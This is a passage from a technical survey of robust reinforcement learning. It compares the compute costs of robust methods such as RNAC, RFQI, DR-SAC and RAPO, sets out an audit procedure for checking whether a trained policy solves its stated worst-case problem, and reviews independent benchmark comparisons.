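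RNPG's inner loop also requires a lot of computation. Each policy evaluation can take 1,000 rounds of robust backups, and each update evaluates both the objective and the constraint. A full run can need 2 million rounds. To reduce the computation per round, Ganguly and colleagues replace the fixed KL radius with a fixed penalty, which removes the search for a dual variable at every state-action pair. The effective radius then varies across state-action pairs.

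### Tuning the radius

Choosing the radius can add more computing time than the robust updates do. Cui and colleagues tried ten radii on the pendulum, four each on Cartpole and LunarLander, and three on Reacher. Four LunarLander runs of 36 minutes take 144 minutes, nine times as long as one SAC run. The ratio is about eight for Cartpole and seven for Reacher. These figures assume one seed per radius and no tuning for SAC.

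RFQI used the same numerical radius as DR-SAC and was not tuned separately. A search over four radii on LunarLander would have taken RFQI about 16 hours. But RFQI's radius is measured in total variation and DR-SAC's in KL divergence, so RFQI might have done better with its own search.

Each candidate policy also needs testing under altered dynamics. Tanabe and colleagues use a grid of ten values per parameter and run 30 episodes at each setting, which comes to 30,000 episodes for three parameters. If each episode lasts 1,000 steps, testing one policy takes 30 million steps, six times as many as Zouitine and colleagues use to train one agent. A coarser grid is enough to discard bad radii, so the full grid can be reserved for the final policies.

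### Costs by method

| Method | Added cost | Simulator requirement | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double sampling, two successors | One extra transition per step, with run time comparable to PPO's | Can return to a given state | Zhou and colleagues |
| Metric-based penalty | One norm per batch | Ordinary simulator | Zhou and colleagues |
| Resampled worst-case dynamics | Extra successors per step, ordinary updates | Random, and can return to a given state | *Bring Your Own (Non-Robust) Algorithm to Solve Robust MDPs* |
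| EPOpt, $\epsilon = 0.1$ after warm-up | 45% of episodes discarded, or 5.5 times the episodes for full batches | Adjustable physics | Rajeswaran and colleagues |
| Domain randomisation | Almost none | Adjustable physics | Tanabe and colleagues |
| RARL | A second policy and its training data | Accepts disturbances | Tanabe and colleagues |
| M2TD3 | A larger critic input and updates to five candidate settings | Adjustable physics | Tanabe and colleagues |
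| DR-SAC | Dual network and autoencoder, up to 2.6 times SAC's time | None, uses a fixed log | Cui and colleagues |
| RFQI | 1,000 inner steps per update, at least 11.3 times the non-robust time | None, uses a fixed log | Cui and colleagues |
| Double-loop policy gradient | A search for the worst model before each policy update | Known transition table | Wang and colleagues |

### Why sample orders do not predict run time

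The theoretical orders in different papers are often for different quantities. RNAC's $\epsilon^{-2}$ is for the number of samples, whereas RNPG's $\epsilon^{-2}$ is for the number of policy updates. Ganguly and colleagues note that robust evaluation for common uncertainty sets takes order $\epsilon^{-2}$ samples per update, so RNPG needs order $\epsilon^{-4}$ samples in total. Reducing the target error $\epsilon$ from 0.1 to 0.01 multiplies $\epsilon^{-2}$ by 100 and $\epsilon^{-4}$ by 10,000.

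The $\epsilon^{-4}$ figure for Wang and colleagues' double loop also leaves out the inner search. Even under the milder tolerance schedule described earlier, the bound on inner gradient steps per update grows in proportion to the number of updates so far. Over $T$ updates, the bound is therefore of order $T^2$ inner steps, or $\epsilon^{-8}$.

The target error also has different meanings. In RNAC, it applies to the final policy or to the average over all updates, depending on the step sizes. Wang and colleagues' guarantee applies to the best policy found during the run, and RNPG's policy must also satisfy the constraint.

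The constants hidden in these bounds can be enormous. For a problem with 10 states, 5 actions, $\gamma = 0.9$ and total cost between 0 and 10, Wang and colleagues' bound requires at least $1.4\times10^{13}$ gradient steps to solve one inner problem to within 0.1. That would take about four hours at a billion steps per second. For river swim at $\gamma = 0.99$, the factors in RNPG's bound multiply to more than 400 million updates, even with the target error and safety margin both set to 1, whereas Ganguly and colleagues ran 1,000 updates.

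The bounds also assume different access to data. Wang and colleagues' bounds assume exact gradients from a known transition table, whereas RNAC's bounds count simulator samples and RFQI's bounds count logged transitions. A robot simulator provides no transition table, so an engineer would first have to estimate one from samples.

A short pilot run on the intended hardware predicts run time better than any of these orders. For EPOpt, the pilot should include iterations from before and after the warm-up, because the later updates process a tenth as many episodes. Multiplying the estimate for one run by the number of radii and the number of seeds gives the total.

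## Checking whether a trained policy solves its stated robust problem

A policy can be robust for reasons unrelated to its stated objective, so good test scores do not show which problem the training run solved. An audit can check whether the implementation matches that objective, and most of the audit needs only the code, the training settings and a frozen copy of the policy.

### The audit in order

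1. Write down the claimed objective, including the uncertainty set, the discount factor, any constraint, and whether the dynamics may change during an episode.
2. Write down what the code minimises, using the loss functions and settings of the actual run.
3. List every substitution between the two. The usual places are the set, the inner minimiser, the estimator, the critic and the policy class.
4. Test each substitution separately, keeping everything else the same.

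Writing down the uncertainty set can already expose a problem. In *RRLS*, Hopper's torso mass varies from 0.1 to 3.0, but the standard Hopper has a torso mass of 3.53. The nominal model is therefore outside the set, and a policy trained only on it is tested entirely on lighter robots.

Constraint satisfaction needs to be measured separately from task success, because a policy can complete its task while violating its constraints. In *RobustRLlib*, a library and benchmark of 17 robust algorithms, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained a robot arm to open a drawer while limiting the strain on its joints. PPO with domain randomisation and a robust safe method both opened the drawer in 99.6% of tests. The safe method stayed within the strain limit in 84% of episodes, but PPO never did.

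A single setting can switch off the robust part of an algorithm. One method in the same benchmark, RAMBO, learns a dynamics model from a fixed dataset and trains that model as an adversary to the policy. For Walker2d, the weight on the adversarial training is zero, so RAMBO's score there comes from a method without an adversary, but it still counts towards the average for robust methods.

The direction of a loss function also needs checking. *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* introduces RAPO, which adds a network to PPO that predicts the dual variable of a KL ball. The exact worst case is a maximum over this variable, but the printed loss trains the network to minimize the target. The loss adds a penalty only when the implied adversary exceeds the KL radius. In the recurring example, a dual variable of 14.8 gives the correct worst-case mean of 7.6. A value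 ten times larger incurs no penalty and gives 4.2, which is far too pessimistic.

RAPO then projects the network's output onto the KL limit by bisection. An exact projection would correct the training target, but the network would then have no influence on that target. Logging the training target next to the exact dual value at a few thousand states would show whether the projection works.

### Why a weak search flatters the policy

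Suppose a tester finds models $P_1,\dots,P_n$ in the uncertainty set and measures the return of the frozen policy $\pi$ under each. Then

$$\min_{P\in\mathcal P} J_P(\pi) \;\le\; \min_{i} J_{P_i}(\pi).$$

The lowest return found in testing is an upper bound on the worst-case return, and a better search can only lower that bound. Testing can therefore disprove a claimed worst-case return but cannot confirm one. If two policies have the same true worst case, the one whose weaknesses are harder to find will look more robust. A fair comparison uses the same search effort for every policy and also tests each policy on the models that gave the others their lowest returns.

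The bound holds only for models inside the stated set. For example, if a drone's payload is fixed for the whole flight, an adversary that changes the payload at every step can lower the return below the true worst case.

Noise can also make the result too low. Suppose 1,000 parameter settings all have the same true return, and each measured average has a standard error of 100. The lowest of these averages will typically be about 320 below the true return. Running new episodes at the selected setting removes this bias.

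Repeated measurements can also catch errors in the search itself. *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems* (Zouitine, Geist and Rachelson, 2024) introduced IWOCS, which alternates between training an ordinary policy on the worst model found so far and searching for a worse one. In four of ten runs on a humanoid stand-up task, the new policy scored between 138,000 and 158,000 on the model it had trained on. The next search selected the same model but recorded a score of 56,700 for the same policy.

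That exactly matches the previous policy's score, so the search may have reused an old result. IWOCS stopped in all four runs because the search returned the same model twice. If the higher scores are correct, IWOCS may have stopped before finding the new worst-case model.

### Tests for a frozen policy

The tester can freeze the policy and train a new adversary to find the dynamics that minimize the policy's return, which is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. The tester can train several adversaries from different seeds and keep the lowest return. An adversary that cannot lower the return of even a non-robust policy is probably too weak for the test.

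The adversary from the original training run is a poor substitute for a separate worst-case test. *RRLS* includes policies trained with Tessler and colleagues' noisy-action method, which mixes an adversary's action with the robot's. In Hopper, these policies scored about 3,140 against their own adversaries but only 6 at the worst physical parameters. In HalfCheetah, they scored 10,990 and −819. The results do not contradict each other, because the two tests use different uncertainty sets, but success against the training adversary clearly did not carry over to the worst physical parameters.

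**A denser parameter search.** Ten evenly spaced values cover Hopper's friction range of 0.1 to 3.0 in steps of about 0.32. If the return can change by 5,000 per unit of friction, the true minimum could be about 800 below the lowest return measured on the grid. Adding points around the lowest returns takes little compute when there are only a few parameters. With more parameters, a tester can use an evolutionary method such as CMA-ES, which samples settings and gradually concentrates on those with the lowest returns.

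Zouitine and colleagues trained a version of IWOCS with each kind of search. The grid version had the better average worst-case score, 2.04 compared with 1.88 for CMA-ES, on a scale where M2TD3 scores 1. But the final test also used a grid, so the grid version may have trained on some of the test settings.

**Training a specialist on the worst model.** The searches above measure how badly a policy can do, but not whether another policy could do better. To check this, the tester can train an ordinary agent on just the worst model found. No policy's worst-case return can exceed the best return achievable under any single model in the set. So if the search was thorough and this specialist barely beats the frozen policy on that model, the frozen policy is probably close to optimal for the robust problem.

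A large gap is harder to interpret when the set is not rectangular. In the coin-toss example from the first section, a policy specialized to the known model earns 4.74, but the best stationary robust policy earns only 2.37.

**Exact dynamic programming.** The tester can run the same training code on a problem small enough to solve with robust value iteration, as Mandal and colleagues did with their cliff. Zouitine and colleagues used a grid world in which wind pushes the robot back with probability $\alpha$, $\alpha^3$ or $\alpha^6$, depending on the corridor. The uncertainty set contained 25 values of $\alpha$ from 0 to 0.5. IWOCS found the worst model after two iterations and reached the same value as robust value iteration.

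This test was easy because stronger wind can only delay the robot, which makes $\alpha = 0.5$ the worst case for every policy. A harder test would use a problem such as the coin toss, where the worst model depends on the policy.

The tester can rerun the whole training code with the uncertainty set's radius at zero, keeping the same seeds, tuning and number of updates. If the resulting policy is still more robust than the baseline, that part of the gain does not come from the uncertainty set. The tester can also vary the radius while keeping the policy fixed. A larger set cannot raise the policy's exact worst-case value, so critic values that rise with the radius indicate an error.

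RAPO's ablations come close to this test. RAPO also trains on several simulators and gives more weight to the harder ones. When this weighting and the dual network were both turned off, performance in Walker2d fell most steeply outside the training range, so the robust parts did help.

Another RAPO ablation, in which a direct numerical search for the best dual variable replaced the network, is harder to explain. The change generally made the policy less robust. The paper attributes this to the limited number of search iterations, but 20 bisection steps narrow an interval to about a millionth of its original width. If the direct solution was accurate, the network's advantage came from something other than solving the KL problem well.

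### A worked case: robust natural actor-critic

RNAC, the algorithm of Zhou and colleagues, is good to audit because their paper gives both the theory and the algorithm used in the experiments. The table covers the double-sampling version.

| Part | Theory | MuJoCo experiments | Possible test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty set | Double sampling with a small radius | Two successors, radius 1/6, slight action noise | Log how far the adversary lowers each target |
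| Inner minimiser | Exact | Exact for two successors | None needed |
| Critic | Linear features | Neural network | Compare its values with returns under worst-case dynamics |
| Policy update | Natural gradient | PPO with a neural network | Run on a small problem with a known solution |
| Final score | Worst-case discounted return | Total undiscounted reward under altered physics | Measure discounted return inside the set |

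The radius and discount factor are quick to check. A radius of 1/6 meets the earlier sufficient condition for stability only if $\gamma$ is below 0.75. The paper's appendix lists a discount factor of 0.99, which makes the radius 33 times larger than the convergence theorem allows. Lowering the discount factor to meet the condition would change the task, because a reward ten steps away would keep less than 6% of its value instead of 90%.

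Failing a sufficient condition does not show that training diverged. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between two value functions $V$ and $W$, and let $s_1'$ and $s_2'$ be the two sampled successors. The adversary can move at most $\delta$ of the weight from one successor to the other, which gives

$$\lVert T^\pi V - T^\pi W\rVert_d^2 \le \gamma^2\Big(\lVert\Delta\rVert_d^2 + \delta\,\mathbb E\big|\Delta(s_1')^2 - \Delta(s_2')^2\big|\Big).$$

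With RNAC's settings, the backup therefore still brings $V$ and $W$ closer if the average difference in $\Delta^2$ between the two successors is less than 12% of the overall average of $\Delta^2$. The action noise is at most 0.005, so the successors are nearly identical, and a smooth critic would probably meet this condition. An engineer can estimate both averages from critics saved at different points in training.

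Similar successors also weaken the adversary. If their values differ by 1 on average, the backup lowers each target by 0.165, which adds up to about 16 over the discounted future. If they differ by 0.01, the total is 0.16, and the robust objective is almost the same as the ordinary one.

A simulator can also produce the worst case inside this set. At each step, it draws two successors and continues from the lower-valued one with probability 2/3. The values should come from a new critic trained to evaluate the frozen policy under the robust backup. Even if this critic is inaccurate, the simulated dynamics stay inside the set, so the return is still an upper bound on the worst-case return.

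Zhou and colleagues report no run with a radius of zero. Ordinary PPO is close to such a run, but double sampling with zero radius still averages two successor values, which makes the targets less noisy. A zero-radius ablation would separate the benefit of this averaging from the effect of the adversary.

The metric-based version needs different controls. Zhou and colleagues believe that its good returns in the unchanged simulator may come from regularising the network's weights, which can improve training. If so, better training may also explain some of the robustness. But the penalty lowers all targets equally and may not regularise the network. Comparing the method with ordinary weight decay, and with subtracting a constant from every target, would help identify the cause.

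Researchers may also substitute a different objective when they choose the final policy. In the TurtleBot experiment, Zhou and colleagues trained all methods for 400 epochs and saved the policy with the highest speed. That rule may have produced good navigation policies, but it does not select the policy with the best worst-case return.

### Sweeping a physical parameter

Many papers train a policy with a ball around the nominal transition probabilities and then test it by changing a physical parameter. RNAC's stiff-joint tests, for example, probably used dynamics outside its double-sampling set, which only reweights outcomes of the noisy simulator.

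To check whether the model with the stiff joint is in the uncertainty set, a tester can run it for one step from a saved state and action, then compare the result with the next states that the training noise can produce. If the result is outside their range, the model is outside the set, whatever the radius.

Such a sweep measures useful transfer but not performance on the stated objective. A policy could tolerate stiff joints and still fail under the worst dynamics inside the ball, or it could handle those dynamics and fail with stiff joints. The RAPO paper acknowledges a similar mismatch. Its objective allows the dynamics to change at every step, but most of its tests fix the physical parameters for a whole episode.

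The RAPO paper also tested a quadrotor carrying a payload on a cable. In the altered test, the payload was 0.5 kg and the cable was 1 m, both twice the normal maximum, and the random forces were stronger. RAPO had an average tracking error of 9.4 cm and no crashes. The other methods had errors of 13.9 to 18.2 cm and crashed in 12% to 40% of episodes. The errors exclude episodes that crashed, so they may understate RAPO's advantage. This is good evidence of transfer to a heavier payload and a longer cable, but it does not show that RAPO found the best policy for its KL ball.

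*RobustRLlib* found that the type of change a method was designed for did not reliably predict where it did best. The version of ATLA with memory and a smoothness penalty trains against false observations, but it led the online methods on disturbed actions as well as disturbed observations. SAC with domain randomisation led on changed dynamics and delayed execution.

Domain randomisation also had an advantage in the locomotion tests because its training varied gravity, body shape and actuator strength, the same three properties that the main tests varied. The training range was 0.9 to 1.1 times their normal values, and the test range was 0.6 to 1.4 times. The comparison therefore does not show how the method handles changes nobody anticipated, although an engineer who knows which properties are uncertain should use that knowledge.

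### Independent comparisons

*RRLS* is the most direct independent comparison, because it searches a grid of physical parameters for each policy's worst return. Other researchers developed M2TD3, and *RRLS* used their official code. It trained every method for 5 million steps with ten seeds on five MuJoCo tasks, each with three uncertain parameters. Scores in the table are scaled so that ordinary TD3 is 0 and M2TD3 is 1.

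| Method | Worst case | Average over the grid |
|---|---|---|
| M2TD3 | 1.00 ± 1.01 | 1.00 ± 0.59 |
| Domain randomisation | 0.52 ± 1.16 | 1.68 ± 0.72 |
| RARL | 0.33 ± 0.73 | −0.30 ± 0.71 |
| TD3 | 0.00 ± 0.60 | 0.00 ± 0.68 |
| Noisy-action training | −0.58 ± 0.45 | −0.58 ± 0.15 |

M2TD3's worst-case advantage over domain randomisation is clearest in Ant, where its unscaled return was 2,323 against 20. In HalfCheetah, domain randomisation did slightly better, with 2,211 against 2,032. M2TD3 had the best worst-case return in Hopper, but it was only 274, compared with its average of 1,193 over the grid.

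Domain randomisation had a better worst case than RARL in HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker, while RARL did better in Ant and HumanoidStandup. The earlier discussion of costs gave the opposite ranking because it followed the paper's text, which contradicts the paper's scores. The scores for M2TD3 and domain randomisation match those in the comparison of time-limited adversaries described earlier, and the two papers share some authors, so they are probably not separate replications.

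IWOCS did better than every earlier method on seven of 11 tasks in worst-case tests, but this comparison is less controlled. Zouitine and colleagues copied the other methods' scores from Tanabe and colleagues' paper. IWOCS also builds on SAC, whereas M2TD3 builds on TD3, and the comparison doesn't include an ordinary SAC policy, so we can't tell how much of the difference comes from the base algorithm.

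*RobustRLlib* is newer and broader, but it reports average scores over a fixed list of environment changes and does not search for the worst one. Its main comparison covers 14 robust and six standard algorithms on 220 altered environments, with five seeds. Scores run from 0 for a poor reference policy, usually a random one, to 100 for a strong one. Robust methods led standard ones by 10.3 points under the mildest changes but by 5.1 under the most severe.

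Part of this lead comes from the choice of base algorithm. Offline methods that generate future states with a learned model scored 9.8 points above the average of all standard methods, but only 2.5 points above IQL, the algorithm they build on (95% interval −0.3 to 4.9). Online methods that train against disturbed or randomised physics showed a clearer gain, scoring 6.6 points above their base algorithms. The gain for ATLA is less certain because its two versions trained for about 5 million steps, while ordinary PPO trained for 2 million.

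Domain randomisation also needs tuning to be a fair baseline. *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints* (2026) found that wider training ranges expose the policy to more kinds of dynamics but make learning harder. The best width depended on the task and the algorithm, so a comparison at one arbitrary width can make domain randomisation look worse than it is.

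### When an imperfect solution is still useful

A policy can be useful even if an audit shows that it does not solve its stated robust problem. The uncertainty set is a guess, so an exact solution for the wrong set may be less useful than a rough solution that handles real changes. Domain randomisation does not optimise the worst case, yet it has worked well on real robots.

There is also some evidence that approximate solutions have only slightly lower worst-case performance. When Zouitine and colleagues trained each SAC policy in IWOCS for longer, worst-case performance improved only slightly. They take this as a sign that the method tolerates imperfect policies and value functions.

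This reply is convincing when the goal is better transfer and the evidence comes from realistic tests against well-tuned baselines. It is weaker when a robust method performs much worse elsewhere. In *RRLS*, RARL improved the worst case but had a lower average return than ordinary TD3 in three of the five tasks. The reply fails when a safety decision depends on a guaranteed minimum return, because good transfer results do not prove that the policy achieves that minimum throughout the uncertainty set.
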